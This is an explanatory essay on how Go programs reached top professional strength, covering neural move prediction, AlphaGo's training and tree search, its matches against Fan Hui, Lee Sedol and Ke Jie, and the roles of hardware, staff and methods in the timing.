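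At 230 Elo points per stone, the 3½-stone gap was about 800 points. If each doubling of computing power added 100 points, closing the gap would take eight doublings. With the same program and a doubling every two years, that would last until 2030. Somebody with enough money could in principle have bought all eight doublings at once, as a machine about 250 times as powerful. But the gain per doubling was already shrinking in the experiments, and nobody in 2014 could tell from Grace's curves whether the gains would stop before a program closed the gap.

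The strength of the top players is uncertain too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) notes that the highest ratings seem to be closer together than the lower ones, although rating systems differ. Wedd's scale puts every 9-dan at the same point, but professionals keep their rank as they age, and Ishida's best years had been in the 1970s. The strongest players of 2014 were better than those who played in these exhibitions, perhaps by half a stone or more. An extra half stone delays the forecast by six months at one stone a year, or by nearly a year and a half at the pace implied by Coulom's ten years.

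## How did AlphaGo work, and what happened in its matches?

Nine months after Crazy Stone beat Yoda, two research groups independently published a new kind of Go program. Each group had trained a neural network to predict where a strong player would move. The program played the move its network rated most likely, without any search. Both programs won most of their games against GNU Go.

### Networks that predicted expert moves

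Predicting moves was an old idea. Crazy Stone already guided its search with a predictor that relied on common patterns of stones and matched the expert's move in 35% of positions. Nobody had made a strong player out of a predictor alone. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) lists several earlier attempts, two of which lost to GNU Go.

The new networks were convolutional, a type that had recently brought great progress in image recognition. A convolutional network receives the board as a stack of 19-by-19 grids, for example one that marks the player's own stones and one that marks the opponent's. Each layer calculates new grids from the previous ones. To get the new number at a point, it multiplies each number in a small patch around that point by a weight, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The weights are the same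 at every point, so the network can recognise a shape it learned in one corner elsewhere on the board. After the last layer, a formula turns the number at each point into the probability of a move there.

Zobrist's 1968 program also updated each point from its neighbours, but Zobrist chose the rule himself, whereas training sets the weights in a neural network. The network starts with random weights and receives millions of positions from human games. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to make the moves the humans played more probable. A layer with 3-by-3 patches carries information only one point further, so the network needs many layers to relate distant stones. With a dozen layers, it can relate stones about a dozen points apart.

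Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained an eight-layer network in about four days on one graphics processor. It predicted 41.1% of the moves in a collection of professional games, and a copy trained on KGS games predicted 44.4%. They didn't give the network the locations of the last few moves, which made the task harder because experts often reply close to the last move. An earlier network's accuracy had dropped from 34.6% to 21.8% without that information. They left it out because they suspected that a network that relied on it would play worse, since real opponents do not always make expert moves.

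Without search, their networks won 85% to 91% of games against GNU Go and 12% to 14% against Fuego. Based on the likely ranks of those two programs, they estimated their networks' rank at about 4 to 5 kyu.

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a deeper network and 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games. Most of the group worked at Google. Their network predicted the expert's move 55.2% of the time. Aja Huang, an amateur 6-dan, tried the same task on a random sample of positions and scored 52%, give or take 6 points. The group also trained smaller networks, to measure how accuracy affects playing strength:

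| Network | Moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters each | 37.5% | 3% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters each | 48.0% | 62% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters each | 51.2% | 84% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters each | 54.5% | 95% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters each | 55.2% | 97% |

A filter is one set of weights that produces one new grid. Clark and Storkey's KGS network predicted 44.4% of moves and won 86% of its games against GNU Go, far more than Maddison's three-layer network, which predicted 48%. This fits Clark and Storkey's suspicion about giving a network the last few moves, as Maddison's networks were, although the designs also differed in other ways.

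The best network won 47% of its games against Pachi, a program that used Monte Carlo tree search, when Pachi had 10,000 playouts per move, and 11% when it had 100,000. This was remarkable for a program that never looked a move ahead. The ten moves the network rated most likely included the expert's choice 94% of the time, so a search could ignore most of the 250 or so legal moves and rarely miss the expert's choice.

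The network was difficult to combine with the search because it was much slower. It took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, and the search could finish about 7,000 playouts in that time. Maddison and colleagues therefore let the search continue while the network ran, and added the network's probabilities to the tree as they arrived. With 100,000 playouts per move, this version beat the network alone in 87% of games.

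Facebook's program Darkforest took the same approach further. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained a network to predict the next three moves instead of one, to encourage longer-term planning. Accuracy on the immediate move rose only to about 57%, but their best version won 73% of games against Pachi at 100,000 playouts, compared with 11% for Maddison's network. It held a steady 3-dan rank on KGS without any search. It was good at whole-board play but sometimes let a large group die, and it occasionally lost a ladder, apparently because ladders are rare in the human games it was trained on.

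Darkforest, searching with 75,000 playouts per move, reached 5 dan, the same rank as Zen and Crazy Stone. A program had already passed that level in a private match a month before Tian and Zhu's paper first appeared.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

AlphaGo, as Silver and colleagues describe it, had four trained components:

| Component | Purpose | Training data | Training time on 50 graphics processors |
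|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Predict human moves | 28.4 million positions from KGS games | About 3 weeks |
| Playout policy | Choose moves very quickly in playouts | 8 million positions from another server | Not stated |
| Self-play policy network | Choose moves that win | 1.28 million games against earlier versions | 1 day |
| Value network | Estimate who will win | 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game | 1 week |

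The policy network had 13 layers and learned from games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS. If $p_\sigma(a|s)$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\sigma$, gives to move $a$ in position $s$, each training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a|s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

where $a$ is the move the human played. This is the rule described above, written as a formula.

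The version of this network that played in matches predicted 55.4% of human moves, no better than Maddison's. The 57% usually quoted for AlphaGo belongs to a larger version, which averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board and took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. When the researchers used the larger version in AlphaGo's search, the program won only 5% of games against the match version, presumably because it had time to consider far fewer positions.

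The network's input was 48 grids. Most recorded simple facts, such as how many empty points a chain had next to it and how recently each stone had been played. Two came from a small separate calculation of where a ladder would work or fail. Silver and Hassabis stressed in their announcement that AlphaGo was not an expert system built from hand-crafted rules. That is largely fair, but programs had often misread ladders, and the ladder grids meant that the network did not have to learn to read them from examples.

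The playout policy was much simpler, a formula based on small patterns. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but chose a move in 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

Next, the researchers copied the policy network and made the copy play games. Its opponent was an earlier version of itself, chosen at random so that it would not learn tricks that worked against only one opponent. At the end of a game, the result $z$ was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training changed the weights $\rho$ after each move $a_t$ by

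$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t|s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z$$

The only new part is $z$, the game's result, which makes every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. Won games contain many bad moves, but over a million games good moves appear in wins more often, so the errors tend to cancel. The self-play network won more than 80% of games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

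### Why each self-play game supplied one position

The value network had almost the same structure but produced a single number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). An output of 0.3 means about a 65% chance of winning. Go programs had lacked a good way to evaluate positions since the 1960s.

When the network was trained on positions from the KGS collection, each labelled with the result of its game, it memorised how particular games ended and predicted the results of new positions poorly. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

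The 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, about 180 from each. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share a label, the game's result. A network can therefore memorise the results of games and learn little about what makes a position good. In effect, the collection contained 160,000 independent results, which was far too few.

Silver and colleagues therefore generated 30 million new games and kept one position from each, in three steps:

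1. Pick a random move number between 1 and 450, and let the human-trained policy network play both sides up to the move before it.
2. Play one completely random legal move.
3. Let the stronger self-play network finish the game. Save only the position just after the random move, with the final result.

The random move and the human-trained network's varied play produced a wide range of positions, and the stronger network's play made the result a better indication of who was ahead. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. One evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as playing out the position 100 times with the self-play network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

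The value network learned to predict who would win if the self-play network played both sides, which can differ from who would win under perfect play. AlphaGo needed search partly to correct for this difference.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, and the networks changed two of its steps. When choosing which move to follow down the tree, the program took the one with the highest score

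$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is its probability according to the policy network, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and $c$ is a constant, set to 5. In plain MCTS, the bonus for uncertainty depends only on the visit counts, so the search has to try every legal move. In AlphaGo, the bonus is proportional to $P$ and falls as $n$ rises, so the search first tries moves a strong human would consider.

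Suppose the search has tried moves from a position 100 times:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If the remaining probability is spread evenly over 200 other moves, none of which the search has tried yet, each has a bonus of about 0.05. The program follows B because it has already visited A 70 times, even though A has a better average and a higher probability.

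The other change came at the end of the path, at a position called a leaf. AlphaGo evaluated it in two ways, with the value network and with one fast playout, and combined the answers. In Silver and colleagues' notation the leaf's value is

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda\,z$$

where $v$ is the value network's estimate, $z$ is the playout's result and $\lambda$ sets how much the playout counts. AlphaGo used 0.5. Say that the value network gives the leaf reached through B a value of 0.30, and that the playout ends in a loss, so $z$ is −1. The leaf's value is then

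$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.35$$

B now has 30 visits, and its average drops from 0.05 to (29 × 0.05 − 0.35)/30, or about 0.04. Its bonus also shrinks slightly, so its score falls from 0.55 to 0.52. That is still the highest score, so the next simulation follows B again. If the playout had ended in a win, the leaf would have been worth 0.65 and B's average would have risen to 0.07. A single noisy playout changes little, and thousands of them gradually determine which moves get more visits.

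When its search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits in the search. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest average result because a few lucky results can inflate an average.

AlphaGo ran many simulations at the same time. To keep them from all following the same path, it temporarily recorded three losses on each move a simulation was following, then removed them when the simulation finished. It added a position to the tree only after the move leading there had been visited more than 40 times, and it used quick pattern-based estimates of the move probabilities until the policy network's were ready.

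AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network supplied $P$, even though the self-play network was a much stronger player on its own. The researchers thought this was because humans choose from a varied set of promising moves, which suits a search, whereas self-play had trained the other network to favor a single best move. The self-play network was therefore used only to produce games for training the value network. AlphaGo also did not use RAVE, the shared move statistics that had helped MoGo so much, because they brought no visible benefit once the policy network supplied the probabilities.

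### What each part was worth

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and had the resulting versions play each other and other programs, with about five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network used the quick pattern-based probabilities instead.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2890 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2416 |
| AlphaGo without playouts | 2177 |
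| AlphaGo without the policy network | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
| Zen | 1888 |
| AlphaGo with the value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| AlphaGo with playouts only | 1457 |
| Pachi | 1298 |

The policy network made the largest difference, adding 959 Elo points to a search that had used only playouts. The value network then added another 474, about two stones. Without any networks, AlphaGo was far weaker than Crazy Stone, so DeepMind did not start from a better conventional program than its rivals had.

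Playouts and the value network also worked much better together than separately. The researchers suggest that they make different kinds of mistakes. The value network approximates the results of games between strong players, while a playout exactly scores a game played with weak moves.

AlphaGo without its value network had roughly the same components as Darkforest with search, but its rating was almost 500 points above Crazy Stone's, while Darkforest only matched Crazy Stone's level on KGS. One reason may be that Darkforest searched only the three or five moves its network rated most likely and then ignored their probabilities. If the move that saved a group was not among them, the search could never find it. AlphaGo kept every legal move available with a small bonus. The measurements also differ, because Darkforest earned its rank against people and AlphaGo's variants mostly played programs.

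The complete AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave them a four-stone handicap, worth about three stones because White kept the komi, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A version running on many machines won 77% of games against the single-machine version and every game against the other programs. The other programs ran on ordinary processors without graphics chips, so the hardware was not equal.

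### Fan Hui, October 2015

Fan Hui, a Chinese-born professional 2-dan, had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. From 5 to 9 October 2015 he played two games a day against the many-machine version of AlphaGo at DeepMind's offices in London. One game each day was formal, with an hour per player and then three periods of 30 seconds. The other was informal, with only the 30-second periods. Fan chose these conditions beforehand, and both sides agreed that only the formal games would decide the match.

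AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games, on the first and last days.

The two results are compatible, because a player who wins 80% of the time has a 33% chance of winning five games in a row and a 26% chance of losing at least two out of five. AlphaGo won 8–2 over all ten games, which corresponds to a lead of about 230 Elo points, or one stone. Fan later told a journalist that the program was "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall". DeepMind kept the match secret until the end of January 2016.

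### What Lee Sedol expected

DeepMind's next opponent was Lee Sedol, a South Korean 9-dan who had won 18 international titles. Lee said in DeepMind's January announcement, "I am confident that I can win," and later predicted a landslide. After studying the games against Fan, he said that AlphaGo had played at the top amateur level and that he could give it a handicap of one or two stones. Jonathan Schaeffer also expected Lee to win, while Hajin Lee, a professional who was secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the players had equal chances.

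Judging by the October games, Lee's estimate was good. Wedd's conversion puts Fan Hui, a professional 2-dan, at 6⅔. If AlphaGo was one stone stronger than him, it was at 7⅔, or 1⅓ stones below a top professional.

The ten games against Fan Hui were a better guide to AlphaGo's strength in October than ratings based on games between programs, which probably overstated its lead over people. Those ratings put the many-machine version of AlphaGo 1,211 points, or more than five stones, above Crazy Stone, which was only about 3½ stones below the top human players. That would have made AlphaGo better than any human already. But the same list put Fan more than four stones above Crazy Stone, when his rank suggested little more than one, which suggests that the gaps between programs were too wide.

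Lee could not know how much the program would improve in the five months before he played it. After the first game in Seoul, the professional Cho Hanseung said it had become much stronger since beating Fan.

### Seoul, March 2016

The match ran from 9 to 15 March, for a prize of one million dollars. The games were played without handicaps, and each player had two hours, followed by three one-minute periods. Both sides agreed to play all five games whatever the score. Hassabis (2016), the head of DeepMind, reported the result of each game in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. Every game ended in a resignation.

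| Game | Date | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | Black | Lee Sedol | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

Lee played aggressively in the first game, and Hassabis said it was close throughout. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, which became the most famous move of the match. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally do this on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo did it on the fifth line, which usually gives the opponent too much secure territory along the edge. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took an unusually long time to reply.

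According to *Neuron Makers*, an online book with no named author, AlphaGo's network estimated a probability of about one in ten thousand that a human would play this move. If that figure is right, it shows what the search added to imitating human players. In the published formula, with $c$ at 5, an untried move with that probability has a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, but 0.5 after a million, so a long enough search will try it. If the leaf values beyond it are good, its average rises, and the search keeps returning to it despite its low probability.

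How much the move mattered is less certain. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that it was apparently the turning point. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, described it as decisive and said that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But An Younggil, a professional 8-dan who analysed the game, called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee, however, said afterwards, "At no time did I feel that I was leading."

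Late in that game, AlphaGo made some moves that looked slack and seemed to give Lee a chance. Like MoGo since 2006, it was maximising its probability of winning rather than its margin. One of its developers explained that it would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points over an 80% chance of winning by 20.

The third game settled the match. Lee attacked early and later started a ko, a fight in which the two sides could capture and recapture forever if the rules didn't forbid immediate recapture. Before recapturing, a player must make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. No serious ko had come up in the first two games, and some observers wondered whether AlphaGo could handle one. AlphaGo handled this one, and Lee resigned after 176 moves.

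### Move 78

In the fourth game, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half, and commentators were beginning to think Lee had lost again. Then Lee, playing White, wedged move 78 between Black's stones in the centre. Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it.

AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. That estimate did not drop sharply until move 87. It then played a series of very poor moves through move 101, and Lee was ahead by move 92. AlphaGo eventually resigned, as it did whenever its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%.

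David Ormerod, who analysed the games for the website Go Game Guru, blamed a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. The search spends few simulations on a move it rates as unlikely, so it may never reach the follow-up that makes the move work. This fits AlphaGo's move score, which gives unlikely moves a small bonus, and the exact sequences that defeated MoGo posed a similar problem. But Ormerod's explanation is a plausible guess, because he offered it before anybody had analysed the program's records of the game.

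AlphaGo's bad moves after the collapse were familiar from other programs, and Tian and Zhu listed the same behaviour among Darkforest's faults. When a program is losing, almost every sensible move leads to a loss in the search, so it may play a pointless threat that wins if the opponent fails to answer it, where a human player would wait for a better opportunity.

Lee had won with White, so he asked to play Black in the last game, which he considered harder, and Hassabis agreed. AlphaGo made what looked like a serious mistake around move 48. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan who commented on the match, suggested that it had missed a well-known capturing trick, the tombstone squeeze. A strong human recognises the pattern at once, but the sequence is long if a program has to work it out move by move. AlphaGo caught up in the middle of the game and won a close endgame, taking the match 4–1.

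A 4–1 result is only moderate evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player. If the two players were equal, a given side would still win by at least 4–1 about 19% of the time. The score also doesn't show how differently the games went. AlphaGo lost one game after its opponent played a single brilliant move and its own play then collapsed.

### Ke Jie, May 2017

Around the start of 2017, an improved version of AlphaGo anonymously played 60 fast online games against professionals and won all of them. In May it played a formal match at the Future of Go Summit against Ke Jie of China, whom an archived web article on computer Go describes as ranked first in the world at the time. AlphaGo won 3–0, according to a University of Alberta timeline. A player no stronger than Ke would have a one-in-eight chance of winning all three games, so the 60 online games are stronger evidence than this match that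 AlphaGo had moved clearly ahead of the best professionals.

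## Why did the win come earlier than many expected?

A year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in even games, the best programs still needed about four handicap stones against top professionals. DeepMind combined new methods with millions of recorded expert moves, and it had far more computing power and a larger team than earlier Go programs had, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most. The best evidence comes from DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on weaker machines, and from programmers elsewhere who used similar methods with fewer people and smaller computers.

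### What the hardware was worth

Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, according to Silver and colleagues. The match list on computer-go.info gives 48 graphics chips, probably by mistake, since the site's graph page gives 176. For the match with Lee, The Economist reported 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, which matches the largest version DeepMind had tested in 2015. But *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that the program used 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

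DeepMind measured the effect of hardware by having copies of the 2015 program play each other on different machines, with two seconds per move:

| Version | Processors | Graphics chips | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 48 | 1 | 2181 | |
| One machine | 48 | 2 | 2738 | 557 |
| One machine | 48 | 4 | 2850 | 112 |
| One machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 | 40 |
| Many machines | 428 | 64 | 2937 | 47 |
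| Many machines | 764 | 112 | 3079 | 142 |
| Many machines (Fan Hui match) | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 61 |
| Many machines (largest tested) | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 28 |

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur level, at about 2200, to professional level, at well over 3000. Miles Brundage therefore argued in his February 2016 essay that comparing AlphaGo on its cluster with Crazy Stone meant comparing the best play achieved with enormous resources to the best achieved by a small team on a small computer. A fair test of the methods would be to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a similar cluster, which nobody had done.

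A rough calculation suggests how such a test would have turned out. In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and had a rating of 1929. Moving it to 1,202 processors would be a little over five doublings. At 100 points per doubling, which is generous for a machine that large, its rating would rise by about 520 points, to about 2450. That is still almost 300 points below AlphaGo on one machine with two graphics chips. More than half of the full AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone would remain.

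Most of the range that impressed Brundage also comes from adding a second graphics chip. AlphaGo normally ran its policy and value networks on separate chips. With only one chip, 40 parallel searches had to wait for the same device, which probably made the smallest version much weaker. Hardware explains about four fifths of the lead over Crazy Stone when measured from the one-chip version, but only a third when measured from the two-chip version. The second figure is more reasonable because a hobbyist could afford two graphics cards.

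The cluster added little strength. Going from 8 graphics chips to 176 gained 250 points, or about one stone. At one doubling every two years, a single machine would have taken nine years to become that much more powerful. But by Grace's estimate, programs had been gaining about a stone a year, so the cluster's gain equaled only about one year of ordinary progress.

That stone still mattered in the match against Fan. DeepMind anchored its rating scale to Fan's published rating of 2908, so the one-machine AlphaGo, at 2890, was about his equal and would have had roughly a 2% chance of winning all five formal games. If the cluster added as much strength in March 2016, AlphaGo on one machine would have been about equal to Lee, since a 4–1 score corresponds to a lead of 240 points. But the version that won 60 online games in a row around the start of 2017 needed only one machine with four TPUs.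 So without a cluster to play on, DeepMind would probably have reached top-level play less than a year later than it did.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute more of the progress to hardware. They compared Go programs from different years and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points. Across Go, chess, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement. But programmers improved their methods as they moved to bigger computers, so some of the gains attributed to hardware in a comparison across years came from better methods. In DeepMind's test, which kept the program the same, a tenfold increase in computing power beyond the full single machine added about 180 points.

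Thompson and colleagues also estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. The figure is rough because they seem to have taken the count of 2,200 chips from press reports of the Lee match. By their own rate, AlphaGo would have been about 950 points, or four stones, weaker on a machine as fast as Deep Blue. This supports Brundage's view that nobody could have built a program of AlphaGo's strength ten or twenty years earlier, even with the same methods.

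### AlphaGo Zero: less hardware to play, more to train

Later versions of AlphaGo became much stronger while using fewer chips during a game:

| Version | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 176 graphics chips | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

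These ratings come from games between programs, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength, but the head-to-head results were lopsided too. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. The program used no playouts, and a single network supplied both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win. Training adjusted this network to predict the moves that the tree search selected and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next searches stronger, which gave it better moves to learn from.

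A large part of the improvement came from the design of the network. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of games. Using residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, gained more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks gained about 600 more. Residual networks, like convolutional networks, came from image recognition, so somebody extrapolating from past Go games would not have foreseen either.

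Training AlphaGo Zero was expensive. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports 4.9 million self-play games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move, but not the number of machines that played them. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* calculates that, at 211 moves per game, the games would have taken 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, or 6,380 TPUs. Renting them at Google's March 2018 price of $6.50 per TPU per hour would have cost almost $3 million. The 40-day run produced 29 million games, so at the same time per move it would have cost about $18 million.

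The 2015 version took far less computing to train. Its three training stages used 50 graphics chips for a total of 29 days, or about four chip-years. This excludes failed experiments and the computing used to play 30 million games for the value network.

Extra training can reduce the computation a program needs during play. Jones (2021) measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero's method. Ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, until play was nearly perfect. The same increase let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Strength rose smoothly, without sudden jumps that might suggest a key insight.

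*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes such scaling as predictable enough to plan a training budget. None of these experiments used full-size Go, so Jones's figure of 500 points may not apply there. If it did, a company that spent a hundred times as much on training as a university group could gain about 1,000 points, a little more than the gap between Crazy Stone and the best players in 2014. But the company would first need a method that turned the extra computation into strength.

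Better methods soon reduced the computing needed for training as well. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares three programs that learned through self-play. DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go took about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's OpenGo, a reimplementation of AlphaZero, took about 74 GPU-years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Wu's own program, KataGo, became stronger than OpenGo after 1.4 GPU-years, using fewer than 30 GPUs.

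Even Coulom eventually built a superhuman Go program, Crazy Zero. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that it reached that level "with limited hardware". So by about 2019 a small group could do what had recently required a large company, although DeepMind had already shown what to build.

### Why human game records were not the bottleneck

AlphaGo learned to predict moves from KGS games, which Clark and Storkey had also used, so DeepMind had no special access to them. Researchers had already trained neural networks to imitate expert moves. Silver and colleagues cite a 2008 paper on this by Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair, and Sutskever later worked on AlphaGo. Between 2008 and 2014, faster graphics chips and better ways to train large networks probably mattered more than additional games.

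AlphaGo Zero showed that a program did not need to learn from human games. Its developers trained another network with the same design on human games from the KGS server. That network started out stronger and always predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of training.

In 2015 human games were useful mainly because they saved computation. AlphaGo's policy network learned from them in the equivalent of about three years on one graphics chip. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run, which used no human games, took the equivalent of about 50 years on one TPU, though it produced a much stronger program. To train AlphaGo's value network, DeepMind had to generate 30 million games of its own. A hobbyist could easily download the KGS games but would have found it much harder to generate that many new ones.

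### A team of 15 to 20

Brundage put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, taking the lower number from a remark by David Silver and the higher one from the author list of the Nature paper. According to that paper, twelve people worked on the neural networks, eight on the search and four on the testing system, and some did more than one of these. Facebook had only one or two people on Darkforest at the time, and two people had written the first version of MoGo.

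DeepMind's team also knew computer Go well. Silver had worked with MoGo's co-author Sylvain Gelly on the shared move statistics that made MoGo so strong, and Aja Huang had written the tournament-winning program Erica. Brundage thought this made AlphaGo less impressive as evidence of general progress in AI, since one should expect progress when a large group of excellent researchers works on a single problem. A wealthy company without this expertise might have taken longer.

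It is hard to measure how much the extra people helped, because nobody can rerun the project with half the staff. The best clue is how much AlphaGo improved in the five months between its matches with Fan and Lee. Its rating rose by almost 600 points, or 2.6 stones. The match results suggest nearly the same gain, since 8–2 against Fan puts AlphaGo at about 7⅔ on Wedd's scale and 4–1 against Lee puts it at about 10. At a stone a year, that improvement would have taken about two and a half years.

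Much of this improvement came from training larger networks for longer and from changing how the value network was trained. The team trained it on games that AlphaGo had played using search, instead of games between policy networks without search, and repeated this process several times. DeepMind reportedly used a similar amount of computing power in both matches, though TPUs let the program evaluate positions faster.

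Google paid for both the people and the chips. It bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for over $500 million, according to the University of Alberta timeline. The three-day AlphaGo Zero run alone would have cost an outsider more than the prize the Ing Foundation once offered for beating its human players without a handicap.

### How far other programs got with neural networks

Programs outside DeepMind had started improving again before outsiders knew how strong AlphaGo was. Darkforest reached 5 dan on KGS. Brundage reports that in January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, one grade above its previous best, reportedly because it had started using neural networks. Programs had won about half their games at four stones for the previous three years, and these gains were signs that the new methods worked for small teams too.

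Zen later played many professionals. The table shows selected full-board games from the list on computer-go.info. The last column gives the level a program would need for an even chance of winning each game, based on Wedd's conversion.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Zen's wins | Level for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi, 9-dan | 3 | 1 of 1 | 6½ |
| Jul 2016 | Cho Hye-yeon, 9-dan | 2 | 1 of 1 | 7½ |
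| Jul 2016 | Zhou Junxun, 9-dan | 3 | 1 of 1 | 6½ |
| Jul–Aug 2016 | Zhou Junxun, 9-dan | 2 | 0 of 2 | 7½ |
| Late 2016 | Cho Chikun, 9-dan | None | 1 of 3 | 9 |
| Mar 2017 | Mi Yuting, Park Jeong-hwan and Yuta Iyama, all 9-dan | None | 1 of 3 | 9 |
| Mar 2017 | Ichiriki Ryo, 7-dan | None | 1 of 1 | 8⅓ |
| Jul 2017 | Zhou Junxun, 9-dan | None | 2 of 2 | 9 |

In the summer of 2016 Zen was at about level 7, two stones from the top. It played its August game without graphics chips or a value network. Its match with Cho a few months later was much closer. Zen won one game in three, which suggests it was only about half a stone weaker than Cho. In March 2015 Cho had been giving the best programs a handicap of three or four stones.

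Zen played Cho on a single server with 44 processor cores and four graphics cards. The 2015 version of AlphaGo, running on 48 processors and four graphics chips, was slightly weaker than Fan Hui, who counts as 6⅔ on Wedd's scale. A year later, Zen was at about 8½, so it was nearly two stones stronger on a similar machine. The real difference was probably smaller, because Zen had newer, faster cards and Cho's best years were in the 1980s and 1990s. Still, better methods mattered more than running on a cluster.

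Other programs got as far as Zen. Fine Art, from the Chinese company Tencent, also beat Ichiriki in an even game in March 2017. In July CGI, a program from a university laboratory in Taiwan, won two even games against Zhou.

These results don't show that other programmers would have found the methods by themselves. DeepMind had described the value network in Nature in January 2016, and the Zen, Fine Art and CGI teams all had time to use that description before their programs' wins in 2017. AlphaGo's success may also have attracted money to its rivals. According to computer-go.info, large corporations put significant resources into Go programs from early 2016, and the Japanese company Dwango sponsored the Zen project.

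### When would it have happened without DeepMind?

Zen's game against Kobayashi is a good starting point for an estimate, because it took place only two months after the Nature paper came out. Zen's strength at that point probably owed little to DeepMind's work. The win puts it at about 6½, which leaves 2½ stones to a top professional. The date when it would have closed that gap depends on the pace:

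| Assumed pace | Stones per year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| MoGo to Zen, 2008–2012 | 1.5 | Late 2017 |
| Grace's long-run average | 1 | September 2018 |
| Handtalk to Crazy Stone, 1997–2014 | 0.6 | Mid-2020 |
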